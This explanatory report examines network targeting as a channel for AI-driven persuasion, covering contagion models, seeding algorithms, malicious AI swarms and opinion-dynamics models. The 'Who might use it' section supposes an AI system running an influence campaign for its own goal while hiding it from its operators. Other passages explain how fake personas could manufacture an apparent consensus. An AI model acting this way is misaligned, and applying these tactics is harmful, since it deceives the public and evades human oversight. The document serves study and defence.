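# Network targeting as a channel for AI persuasion and manipulation

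## What network targeting is and what an AI system could add

Network targeting means choosing whom to approach based on their position in a social network, so that influence spreads from them to other people. Companies do it when they pay a popular reviewer to try a product, and health workers do it when they ask a respected villager to recommend a vaccine. Researchers now ask whether an AI system that can model a social network and talk to the people in it could use this method to shift public opinion or to reach people in power through those around them.

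In a hypothetical office of ten people, seven work closely together, and one of them, Priya, knows the other six. Marcus is outside that group and knows only three people. Two of them are in the group and between them know everyone else in it. The third is Lena, who works at another site and whose only other contact is Owen. If everyone who hears a piece of news tells everyone they know, news that starts with Priya reaches six others after one round of telling and seven after two. News that starts with Marcus reaches three others after one round and all nine after two. News that starts with Owen reaches only Lena and Marcus after two rounds.

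Network researchers call each person a node and each relationship between two people a tie. A person's degree is the number of direct ties they have, so Priya has degree six, Marcus three and Owen one. Degree is the simplest measure of centrality, which is how important a person's position in the network is. Another measure, betweenness centrality, counts how many of the shortest paths between other people run through a node. Marcus has the highest betweenness because everything that passes between the group and the other site goes through him. A seed is a person whom somebody approaches directly in the hope that a message or behaviour will spread from them. Spillover is the effect on people whom nobody approached. If persuading Priya also changes Marcus's mind, the change in Marcus is spillover. There is little point in choosing seeds by their position unless there is a fair amount of spillover.

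### Simple and complex contagion

The office news is a simple contagion, because a single exposure can be enough to spread it. In a complex contagion, people adopt something only after reinforcement from several contacts. *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making* quotes Centola and Macy's definition, which sets the minimum at "contact with two or more sources of activation".

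Guilbeault and Centola (2021), in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, model this with a threshold. Each person *i* adopts once *T*<sub>i</sub> of their contacts have adopted. The threshold can also be a fraction of their contacts. At each time step, everyone whose threshold has been met adopts, and nobody drops out. A threshold of one contact gives simple contagion.

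Now suppose the ten office workers are deciding whether to go on strike, and each will join only once two people they know have joined. Recruiting just one person brings in nobody else. Recruiting Priya and any one of her six contacts brings in the rest of the group of seven, and then Marcus, who knows two of them. Recruiting Marcus and Lena brings in nobody else, because no one knows both. Marcus was the better choice for spreading news, but here he can't bring in any of the group unless the organiser also recruits one of its members. Owen knows only one person, so he will join only if the organiser recruits him directly.

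Guilbeault and Centola found the same pattern on a larger scale when they simulated spread across 74 real friendship networks of American adolescents. With a threshold of one, everyone adopted no matter how the seed was chosen. With thresholds from two to six, seeds with the highest degree or betweenness produced fewer adopters than seeds chosen by a measure that counts only paths with enough parallel ties to carry reinforcement. Above six, hardly anything spread. The difference matters most for ties between separate communities. One acquaintance can carry news across, but *On the role of diffusion dynamics on community-aware centrality measures* reports that a narrow bridge rarely carries a complex contagion, and that someone with few seeds has to start inside the communities.

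Guilbeault and Centola simulated spreading on real networks, so their result shows how much depends on the threshold, but not what the threshold is for, say, an opinion about a tax. They also point to social media findings in which the people with the highest degree and betweenness were often not the most influential in spreading political messages, and they explain this by calling such messages complex contagions. If they are right, the obvious strategy of targeting whoever has the most connections is often a poor one for politics.

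### The chain that has to hold

For network targeting to work as a means of mass influence, five things have to go right:

1. Whoever runs the campaign obtains the network, or infers it well enough.
2. They choose seeds whose position suits the kind of spread they want.
3. They win those seeds over.
4. The seeds pass the message on, and their contacts respond to it.
5. The effect lasts until it matters, for instance until a vote or a decision.

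Some invented numbers show how these depend on one another. A campaign approaches 100 people and wins over one in ten. Each convert raises the matter with 10 contacts, and one listener in fifty comes round. That makes ten converts directly and two by spillover. Suppose the campaign instead picks people who would each raise it with 30 contacts. If they are just as easy to win over, the total goes from 12 to 16. But well-connected people may be harder to win, since more people are already after their attention. If the campaign wins only one in twenty of them, the total falls to 8. (The sum leaves out later rounds of passing on, complex contagion and any fading of the effect, all of which could change the answer a lot.)

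An AI system would help with some of the five more than others. Part of the network is easy to observe because follower counts are public on social media platforms, but a list of followers is weak evidence of who trusts whom. Choosing the seeds is a computing problem, and seeding algorithms do not need a language model.

AI's most obvious advantage is in winning people over, whether by persuasion or manipulation, because one system can hold a very large number of separate conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, judges that today's systems beat professional persuaders in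 the laboratory but probably not in the real world. Linch adds that this is surprisingly hard to know, and that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

It is harder for an AI system to improve how the message spreads from person to person. Someone convinced by a chatbot still has to decide to bring the subject up with friends, and being convinced is often not enough reason to do so. Fake accounts can get around this by playing the part of the friends.

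### Who might use it

Three kinds of actor could use this channel: a human operator with AI tools, a platform that controls what its users see, and an AI system pursuing its own goal.

In the familiar case, a human operator uses the AI system. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that US adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, although it was unclear whether they were using those tactics against the midterms. Senator Mark Warner told her that such tools can help foreign actors "identify audiences to target". In August 2025 Axios, in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a China-based technology company that seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. (An influence operation is an organised effort to shape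 beliefs or behaviour that hides its origin, sponsor or coordination.) Network targeting differs from identifying an audience because it uses information about who talks to whom. An operator can pick out young voters in one state without that information, and it is unclear from Warner's remark which of the two he meant.

A platform starts from a much stronger position. It already has the network data and can see who passes what to whom. It doesn't need to win over any seeds, because it can show a post to more people directly by ranking it higher. This use would also be the hardest for outsiders to detect, since the platform controls most of the data they would need.

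People set the goals in every campaign this section mentions. An AI system acting for itself would have to go through all five steps without anyone asking it to, and probably while hiding the effort from the people who run it. Most of the evidence on network targeting concerns human operators, and a good part of it concerns operators who had no AI. These studies of seeding and propaganda can help assess whether an AI system could succeed if it tried, but not whether it would try.

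### The case for concern

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep persistent identities and memories. They work toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. They need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms at once. By contrast, older coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while misrepresenting who runs them, relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts.

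They argue, roughly, that agents can use systems that map social networks at scale, pick out key communities and their beliefs, and infiltrate the vulnerable ones with tailored appeals that win followers. Once inside, the agents can plant the same narrative in many separate communities and like one another's posts, so the view seems to have broad support. On this account, people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so a false consensus changes real people's views. The swarm also tests many variants of each message, keeps what works, and runs continuously.

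In the office strike example, a swarm supplies the missing second colleague. Complex contagion ordinarily protects a community against a single persuasive outsider, because one source is not enough. A swarm of apparently independent personas could overcome that protection without recruiting anyone central. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could work from the edges of a network, where they say mobilisation often begins, rather than from influential positions. This seems to be the strongest part of their case, and it depends less on finding the perfect seed than the phrase "network targeting" might suggest.

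The article is a Policy Forum, a format for policy argument, and reports no experiment of its own. It draws on work in which language models wrote convincing falsehoods and shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. The authors make what they call "conditional claims" about harms to democracy, which may occur depending on how platforms, advertising markets and moderation work. They base their proposed defences, including an international AI Influence Observatory, on the same forecast.

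They cite a simulation for the sentence about mapping networks and winning followers. In *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, a 2019 preprint revised in 2023, Truong, Lou and colleagues modeled a social media platform using a follower network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. They added fake accounts that post low-quality messages, set the chance that a real account follows any given fake one, and measured the quality of posts in real users' feeds. At a 10% chance, average quality fell to less than half its level without the fakes. Because the chance of winning followers is an input, the model doesn't show how easily an AI agent could win them. It also doesn't test persuasion, since the simulated users have no opinions.

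The model does test targeting, with a counterintuitive result. Fake accounts did more damage by spreading themselves widely than by concentrating on influential users. An earlier version of the model, in Lou, Flammini and Menczer's *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019), suggests why. When few people followed the fakes, targeting hubs (accounts with very many followers) did only slightly more harm than targeting at random. Above a follow rate of about 1%, it did less harm than random targeting, because the hubs' feeds filled up with junk and could not get much worse, while many ordinary accounts followed no fakes at all. This is one model with one measure of harm, and an operator who wants to reach a particular minister, or to tip a close vote in one town, has a different goal. Still, the model is odd support for a claim about "more precise targeting". Filippo Menczer is an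 author of all three papers.

The co-authors also mix observation and forecast when they write for a wider public. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus writes that the group "foresee" swarms acting in concert, and a few lines later describes them as "now emerging". His example is a Russia-linked bot farm with 968 accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in 2024. The case shows that operators use AI to run many accounts posing as Americans, but not that the accounts mapped a network, adapted to it or changed anyone's mind. In The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs*, another member of the team says they "believe" that current technology already lets malicious organisations deploy large numbers of autonomous, adaptive agents. That claim about the technology is easy to accept in late 2026, but whether such agents would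 shift public opinion is uncertain.

### Do such campaigns move opinion at all?

Schroeder and colleagues cite the most awkward precedent, a large Twitter operation run in 2016 by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a sign of the limits of human-run operations, which cost too much, post too slowly and learn too little from their mistakes. AI could help with each of these problems. But the result is equally consistent with political posts from strangers having little effect on people's views, however numerous or well written the posts are. If that is the right explanation, better AI would mostly produce more and better posts with little effect.

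In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains an open question for the field whether those campaigns influence public opinion. She opens with Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. This example shows a real change in how propagandists work, but not whether the campaigns affected their audience.

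One reply is that opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argued this in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix in December 2026. They had followed 11 invented stories accusing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corruption, which a Russian campaign passed to paid influencers over about a year and a half. The stories contained words that almost nobody had used with his name before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could measure each story's share of the talk about him on X. That share averaged about 8% in the week after a story appeared.

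That is a large share, and because it started near zero, it is hard to attribute to anything but the campaign. It is also the closest example here to network targeting, since the influencers served as seeds within communities that were ready to believe the stories. A keyword count includes people who mock or rebut a story as well as those who believe it. Linvill thinks that this need not trouble the Russians, who want to change what people talk about, and that policymakers may then mistake the talk for what the public believes. The message counts don't measure whether any policymaker has made that mistake.

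## Algorithms for choosing whom to seed

The problem of choosing seeds came to computer science from marketing. Domingos and Richardson's *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001) argued that companies undervalued some customers by counting only what each would buy. A customer also has a network value, which is the expected profit from the people she influences, the people they influence in turn, and so on. She may therefore be worth winning over even if that costs more than she will ever spend. A company can also waste money on a good customer whose friends would have persuaded her anyway.

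They estimated this value for 9,585 users of a film-rating website, using one film, and found that a few users had very high network values. A value of 20 means that marketing to that person is like marketing to 20 more people for free. Choosing a group was harder because each person's network value depends on who else the company approaches. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they used shortcuts, with no guarantee of how close these came to the best choice.

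Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, supplied the guarantee and stated the problem now called influence maximization: given a network, a rule for how adoption spreads and a budget of *k* seeds, find the *k* people who together produce the largest expected spread.

### Two models of spread

The independent cascade model is a probabilistic form of simple contagion. Everyone who adopts gets one chance to convince each contact who has not yet adopted. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what has happened before. The process stops when no attempts remain.

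In the linear threshold model, a person adopts once the combined weight of their contacts who have already adopted reaches the person's threshold. Each weight measures how much pressure a contact puts on the person, and the weights for any one person sum to at most 1. The model draws each person's threshold at random between 0 and 1 because nobody running a campaign knows the real thresholds.

The linear threshold model is closer to simple contagion than its name suggests. A contact with a weight of 0.2 has a 20% chance of being enough on its own, because a random threshold falls below 0.2 that often. When Kempe and colleagues ran the model and a version of the independent cascade on the same network, the results were strikingly similar.

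In either model, σ(*A*) is the expected number of people, including the seeds, who have adopted by the end if the campaign starts with seed set *A*.

### Why nobody can simply compute the best seeds

There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways to pick ten seeds from the 10,748-person network that Kempe and colleagues used. The number of options doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since clever methods often avoid checking them all, but Kempe and colleagues also proved that influence maximization is NP-hard in both models. A fast method for always finding the best seeds would therefore also give a fast method for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

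For the independent cascade, the proof rewrites one of those problems, set cover, as a seeding problem. Suppose a charity can pay for *k* radio transmitters, each transmitter site covers certain towns, and the charity wants to know whether any *k* sites would cover every town. The proof builds a network in which each site and each town is represented by a person, and each site's person is certain to convince the people representing the towns it covers. Anyone who could always find the best *k* seeds in that network could also tell whether *k* sites can cover every town.

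### Diminishing returns

The problem is easier to solve because seeds' audiences overlap. Suppose A has 10 followers. B has 9, of whom 8 also follow A. C has 6, none of whom follow A or B. A, B and C don't follow one another, the transmission probability is 0.5, and the message spreads for only one step.

Choosing seeds by follower count picks A and B. Three people follow only one of them, and each hears the message with probability 0.5. Another 8 follow both and hear it with probability 0.75, since they miss it only if both attempts fail. On average, 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 followers hear the message, and the two seeds bring the total to 9.5. A and C have 16 followers, none of them shared, of whom 8 hear it on average, so the total with the seeds is 10. C is therefore a better partner for A than B is, even though C has fewer followers.

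B alone is worth 5.5 people, but adding B to A is worth only 3.5. C is worth 4 either way. Mathematicians call a function submodular if it has diminishing returns of this sort. Formally, if *S* is contained in *T*, then adding *v* to *S* gains at least as much as adding *v* to *T*:

σ(*S* ∪ {*v*}) − σ(*S*) ≥ σ(*T* ∪ {*v*}) − σ(*T*)

Kempe and colleagues proved that adding seeds brings diminishing returns under the independent cascade on any network, however many steps the message travels. They imagine tossing a coin for each tie before the campaign begins. With probability *p* the tie is "live", meaning that an attempt along it would succeed. A person then adopts exactly when a path of live ties leads to them from a seed. A new seed adds only the people whom the existing seeds don't reach, and a larger set of seeds leaves fewer of those. Returns therefore diminish for every possible result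 of the coin tosses, and so also on average. The same argument works for the linear threshold model if each person keeps at most one incoming tie, chosen with a probability equal to that contact's weight.

### The greedy guarantee

The greedy method picks the single best seed, then repeatedly adds the seed that increases reach the most, until it has *k* seeds. In the example, it picks A first, which reaches 6 people, and then C. Kempe and colleagues took the guarantee for this method from an older theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. In the proof below, OPT is the reach of the best possible set, and the gap is the difference between OPT and the current reach.

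1. Adding all *k* of the best seeds to the current set would bring its reach to at least OPT, because extra seeds never reduce the reach. Together, then, they would close the gap.
2. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those *k* seeds separately to the current set sum to at least the gap. So at least one of them would close 1/*k* of it or more.
3. The greedy method takes the best seed available, so it closes at least that much. What remains is at most (1 − 1/*k*) of the previous gap.
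4. The gap starts at OPT. After *k* picks it is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> × OPT, and (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%.

Greedy selection therefore gets at least 1 − 1/*e* of the optimum, a little over 63%. With two seeds the bound is 75%, and with ten it is 65%. Nobody has an efficient way to compute σ exactly, so Kempe and colleagues estimated it by simulating the spread 10,000 times for each set of seeds. Using estimates lowers the guarantee slightly, but more simulations can make the reduction arbitrarily small.

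Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose that transmission is certain, the budget is two, and one candidate has four followers. Two other candidates have three followers each, and each shares two of them with the first candidate but none with the other. The greedy method chooses the first candidate and then either of the others, reaching five followers. Choosing the other two would reach six.

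The guarantee is relative to the best possible result under the model. If the best seeds reach 40 people, greedy selection reaches at least 25, but no algorithm can reach as many people as a mass campaign would. The guarantee also depends on diminishing returns, which do not hold when people have fixed thresholds. In the office strike, where everyone needs two colleagues to join first, recruiting Priya alone gains one person, and recruiting one of her contacts after her gains seven. Kempe and colleagues showed that when everyone has a fixed threshold of this general kind, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best seeds (assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP).

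### How well it works on a real network

Kempe and colleagues tested greedy selection on a coauthorship network of physicists with ties between about 53,000 pairs. Under the linear threshold model, greedy selection reached about 18% more people than seeding the physicists with the highest degree, and over 40% more than seeding those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Many of the best-connected physicists were clustered together, so seeding all of them wasted seeds.

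The size of the advantage depended on how easily the message spread. In the independent cascade with *p* at 1%, each seed won over only about three more people on average. At 10%, a single well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Seeding more hubs then added practically nothing because the first cascade had already reached them. With more than 12 seeds, picking people at random beat both centrality-based methods, an early sign of a result that economists later made precise.

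The researchers simulated the spread on a real network and chose the transmission probabilities themselves. The same is true of nearly all the work in this field. *SP-GCRL* (2026), a paper on seeding with incomplete networks, observes that both standard models rest on strong assumptions of independence and stability that may not match how things actually spread.

Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. In an expanded version of their article, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) review others' methods for speeding up greedy selection. The most important one, by Borgs and colleagues, picks a random person, traces live ties back to everyone who could have reached them, and repeats this many times. People who turn up in many of these samples make good seeds. This gives practically the same guarantee as greedy selection, in a time that grows only slightly faster than the network. *Maximizing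 Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) removes one of the last inefficiencies, a running time that grew in proportion to the number of seeds. An operator with a complete map of a large network and a correct model of how people influence each other could find good seeds with little computation, but the map and the model are hard to get.

### The friendship paradox and one-hop targeting

The friendship paradox offers a way to find well-connected people without a map of the network. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because someone with many friends appears on many people's friend lists.

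To derive it, pick a tie at random and then pick one of the two people it joins. A person with *d* ties has *d* chances of coming up, so the probability of landing on someone is proportional to their degree. Weighting each person's degree by that probability gives the mean degree of a neighbour:

E[*d*²] / E[*d*] = E[*d*] + Var(*d*) / E[*d*]

Here E[*d*] is the mean degree in the whole network and Var(*d*) is the variance of degree. Since a variance can't be negative, the neighbour's mean degree is at least E[*d*], and it is higher whenever people differ in how many ties they have. The difference grows as ties become more unequally distributed.

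One-hop targeting uses this. The campaign picks people at random, asks each of them to name a friend, and seeds the friends. Everyone names one friend, however many they have, so the method differs slightly from picking a random tie. In a network where one hub knows nine people who know nobody else, the mean degree is 1.8 and the formula gives a mean of 5 for a neighbour. One-hop targeting gives seeds with a mean degree of 8.2, because nine times in ten it starts from one of the nine and reaches the hub. In other networks its seeds can have a lower mean degree than the formula gives, but on average never lower than people picked at random, provided that everyone has at least one friend to name.

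The friendship paradox concerns only degree, and a person with a high degree is not necessarily a good seed. Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Seeding with Costly Network Information* that one-hop targeting, unlike greedy selection, has no theoretical guarantee under any model of contagion, and field trials of one-hop targeting have given mixed results.

### A few more random seeds

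One-hop targeting still requires asking people about their friends. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018) examines what would happen if a campaign ignored the network and spent the money on extra seeds instead. It compares random seeding with the best possible seeding, which no real campaign could achieve because it requires a complete map of the network and advance knowledge of which conversations will succeed.

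The live ties from the earlier proof show why random seeding does so well. If people pass a message on often enough, the live ties join a large share of the population into one giant cluster and leave everyone else in tiny ones. A seed anywhere in the giant cluster reaches all of it, so the all-knowing rival needs only one seed there. More seeds hardly help the rival, because only tiny clusters are left. If the giant cluster contains 30% of people, a single random seed misses it 70% of the time, but ten random seeds all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7<sup>10</sup>).

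Random seeding can work even in a network with a few enormous hubs. It will almost never pick a hub, but it is likely to pick some of a hub's many contacts, who can pass the message on to the hub. In a star-shaped network, where everyone knows the hub and nobody else, and each attempt to pass on the message succeeds half the time, six random seeds inform the hub with a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 98%. The message then spreads almost as if the campaign had started with the hub.

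Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi's theorem for random networks depends on how many contacts each informed person tells on average. Let *d* be the average number of contacts and *c* the probability that an informed person gets the message across to a given contact. If *cd* is above 1, then in a large enough network random seeding needs only a small number of extra seeds to do as well as an all-knowing planner. If *cd* is 1 or less, even that planner reaches only a share of the population that shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

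Random seeding needs only a few extra seeds in simulations too. In a random network of 1,000 people with *cd* at 1.5, seven random seeds got at least 95% of the reach of five optimally chosen ones. On a part of Facebook's network with nearly 4,000 people, where the message had a 5% chance of passing along each tie, ten random seeds reached more people than eleven chosen by a standard measure of centrality. Selecting by centrality kept yielding people from the same well-connected core. Mapping a network, by contrast, can be expensive. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate of about $190,000 and over eight months for surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages.

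An AI system that can hold thousands of conversations at once can add seeds with very little effort, and the easier it is to add seeds, the less useful a map of the network becomes. If political messages spread as simple contagions, a capable AI persuader should probably talk to more people instead of choosing targets by their position in the network. A platform already has the map, so it would save no effort by ignoring it.

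### When extra seeds are not enough

Akbarpour and colleagues caution that their result is not a general case against targeting. It holds only under several conditions, some of which look doubtful for political persuasion.

The most important assumption is that the contagion is simple. In a complex contagion, where people need more than one exposure, scattered seeds may get nowhere because they rarely share a contact, like Marcus and Lena in the office strike. The result may still hold if enough people need only one. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* that central seeds did matter for farmers in Malawi, and they think complex contagion is one reason.

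The time a message has to spread also matters. In the star network, if the message can travel only one step, a campaign that doesn't seed the hub reaches at most one person beyond its seeds. Akbarpour and colleagues simulated spread in Indian villages and found that when spread stopped after one or two rounds, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match central seeding. With four rounds, random seeding always needed fewer than seven extra seeds. A campaign that starts in the last week before a vote may be closer to the case with one or two rounds.

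When *cd* is below 1, there is no giant cluster to hit. In the previous section's hypothetical campaign, each convert persuaded only 0.2 other people on average, so a seed's direct contacts would make up most of the spillover. Choosing seeds with more contacts could multiply the spillover, but from a small base. This seems a more realistic picture of political persuasion than a cascade that reaches a third of the population, though that is a guess, and *cd* surely varies a lot between messages.

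The theorem also counts everyone equally. Ten more random seeds do little for an operator who has to reach one particular minister.

A map of the network may be worth more to people trying to stop a message than to people trying to spread one. Suppose one random person in the star network picks up a false story, and the defender can warn people in advance not to pass it on. Warning the hub stops the spread completely. Warning people at random does very little unless the defender warns most of the network, because the story travels through the hub and a random warning will almost certainly miss it. Akbarpour and colleagues mention fake news as a case where network information could be highly valuable for this reason.

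### Seeding with part of the map

Most campaigns will know only part of the network. In *Influence maximization under limited network information*, Ou, Buskens and colleagues (2022) studied an extension of one-hop targeting that needs little network data, for contagions that need reinforcement. The campaign asks a random 15% of people to name one friend each, finds out how many ties each named friend has, and seeds those with the most. In simulations on ten real networks of 100 to 7,600 people, this method, with some exceptions, beat ordinary one-hop targeting given 50% more seeds and random seeding given twice as many. It also beat picking the best-connected people from a random 30% of the network. The researchers attribute this to the seeds being well connected but still spread across the network.

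Eckles and colleagues studied how much of a network a campaign must observe to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reach. If the campaign learns about ties one at a time, the number it has to check may grow with the square of the population. In their second approach, the campaign seeds one random person, records who adopts, and repeats, without mapping ties. They suggest using traceable coupons to do this. In the star network, nearly every trial starts from someone other than the hub, but the hub repeatedly appears among the adopters, so the algorithm picks it.

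The number of trials this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of seeds and hardly at all with the size of the population, so relatively little information is enough even for a large population. Anyone who can see who shares what on a platform already has something like the results of such trials, although people may share a post without believing it.

The guaranteed reach is 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible reach, minus a fixed share of the whole population. With a million people and a share of 1%, the subtraction is 10,000 people, so the formula guarantees nothing unless the best seeds would reach more than about 16,000. A campaign can make the share smaller by running more trials, but the guarantee is still weak for messages that don't spread far.

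A campaign can also choose its seeds one at a time, based on who has already adopted. *Probing Limits of Information Spread with Sequential Seeding* (Jankowski, Szymanski and colleagues, 2018) simulated campaigns that activate one seed, wait for the cascade to die out, and then choose the next seed from the people it missed. On six real networks of 1,500 to 17,000 people, this reached about 7% more people on average than using all the seeds at once. Even when sequential seeds were picked by degree alone, they beat all-at-once greedy selection in 92% of cases. Waiting avoids using a seed on somebody who would have adopted anyway, which greedy selection has to predict. However, sequential seeding takes longer, and the campaign has to be able to see who has adopted.

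The best way to choose seeds depends on the network's structure. *Benchmarking seeding strategies for spreading processes in social networks* (Montes, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) tested ten strategies on five real networks and 540 artificial ones, and ranked them by how quickly a simple contagion reached everybody. Spreading the seeds across communities was generally best in sparse networks with distinct communities, while central seeds usually worked best in denser networks. In two of the real networks, seeding the most tightly connected core was slower than seeding at random, so someone who doesn't know the network's structure could easily pick a strategy that is worse than random.

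### Learned methods and language models

Most recent work tries to replace hand-designed rules with machine learning. Some methods use a graph neural network, which learns to describe each person in a network by combining information about their neighbours, and can then predict who would make a good seed. Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out seeds and is rewarded for the resulting spread. *Influence Strength Estimation in Hyperbolic Space for Social Influence Maximization* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning still needs a model of how influence spreads to define the reward. A program trained this way learns to exploit that model, including its errors.

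Newer methods do not always outperform older ones. *Graph Neural Networks for Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (2026) tested a graph neural network on a related task, finding a small group of people such that everyone else knows at least one of them. Its seven test networks, which included dolphins, Renaissance Florentine families and the characters of *Les Misérables*, had at most 77 members each. A simple greedy method was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 6% against 7%, and was faster on every network. The neural network might be faster on much larger networks, but the paper did not test this.

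The older algorithms are still the standard benchmarks. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026), which uses simulated networks to develop new algorithms, compares its results with those of two algorithms from 2015 and 2018 that build on Borgs and colleagues' backward method. It also compares them with those of DeepIM, a learned method that needs separate training for each network.

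*SP-GCRL* describes using contrastive learning for incomplete networks. The program is trained on several altered copies of the same network, with some people or ties missing, and learns descriptions of people that stay much the same across the copies. This is a sensible way to cope with ties that are missing at random. It is less clear whether it would cope with ties that people deliberately keep private, because those are not a random sample.

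Researchers have used language models to choose whom to seed in at least two ways. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted as Evolutionary Optimizers* (2025) uses a language model in an evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of possible solutions, combines and alters them, and discards the worst. Having the model choose which solutions to keep worked better than most standard rules and about as well as the best of them. GPT-3.5, the weakest model mentioned, did much worse. The paper also reports that a description of every person in a large network quickly became too long for the model to read, so an ordinary program had to narrow down the candidates first. Models have improved a lot since then, so the exact limits are out of date.

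*Bridging Visualization and Optimization* (2025) uses language models that can also read images to propose a set of seeds. A conventional search then tries swapping each seed for one of its neighbours, using 5,000 simulated cascades to check whether the swap helps. Because both steps shape the final set, it is hard to say how much of its quality is due to the language model.

An AI agent running a campaign could call one of the older algorithms as a tool. All of these papers score their seeds by calculation or simulation, so they don't show whether the chosen people would persuade anybody.

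### Inferring who influences whom

A language model might be more useful for mapping the network than for choosing whom to seed. An operator working from public data often has no list of friendships and must infer ties from what people do.

In 2001, Domingos and Richardson had to estimate who influenced whom without data on friendships. They had only 2.8 million ratings of films by about 73,000 people, so for each user, they treated the five people with the most similar ratings as the ones who influenced her. They assumed that the website, like other recommendation systems of the time, predicted what a user would like from the ratings of similar users, so one person's rating could change what another person saw recommended. Without this assumption, similar ratings might show only that two strangers had the same taste.

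Inferring influence from similar behavior is reasonable on a recommendation site, but not with most other public data. Two accounts that keep posting the same articles may be influencing each other, or they may just read the same newspaper. *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, a later paper by Richardson and Domingos, studies websites where customers review products and advise each other. Data from these sites is closer to a record of influence.

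Their 2001 test also shows how hard it is to check an inferred network. The model's predictions about who would rate each of 12 new films had a correlation of 0.18 with what people did. They considered this remarkably high, because the model's only information about a film was its genre. But a model can predict who will rate a film without being right about who influenced whom. They also didn't run a real campaign, and instead calculated profits from a range of assumed values for how strongly marketing affects people.

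A language model could look for evidence of influence that a similarity score misses, such as one person regularly asking another for advice or changing position after an argument. This might well show who influences whom better than a list of followers does. Testing it would require comparing the inferred ties with known cases of one person changing another's mind. The most reliable way to get such cases is to seed some people at random and see what their contacts do.

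## Mathematical models of opinion and of an adversary who shapes it

The cascade models in the previous section assume that a person adopts once and never goes back. That assumption suits news or a new product better than a view about taxes, which can be strong or weak and can drift back to where it began. Opinion models therefore give each person a number, say from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour), and describe how it changes as people hear from their contacts. An account used to shift opinions in these models usually has to keep talking, because everyone else does too, whereas a seed in a cascade is no longer needed once the message is spreading.

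### Averaging, with and without an anchor

The simplest opinion model is DeGroot's. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own current opinion and those of their contacts:

*x*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*)

Here *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's weights sum to 1. In a connected group, this repeated averaging normally ends in consensus. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, point out that real networks rarely if ever get even close to consensus, which is why researchers developed richer models. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version, people stay anchored to a starting view *s*<sub>i</sub>, which enters the average again in every round:

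*x*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = *a* *s*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*)

The anchor *a* is the weight on the starting view, and *a* and the other weights together sum to 1.

Suppose everyone in a group starts at 0, and somebody adds a covert account that always says 1. Everyone gives this account a weight of 0.05. With no anchor, they give the other 0.95 to the group itself, so the group's distance to 1 shrinks by 5% per round. The group passes 0.5 after 14 rounds and 0.9 after 45, and it eventually approaches 1. With a weight of 0.01, it would also approach 1, but about five times as slowly.

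If everyone has an anchor of 0.5, a weight of 0.45 is left for peers. The group settles where *x* = 0.45*x* + 0.05, so *x* = 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. It gets most of the way there in three rounds and then levels off.

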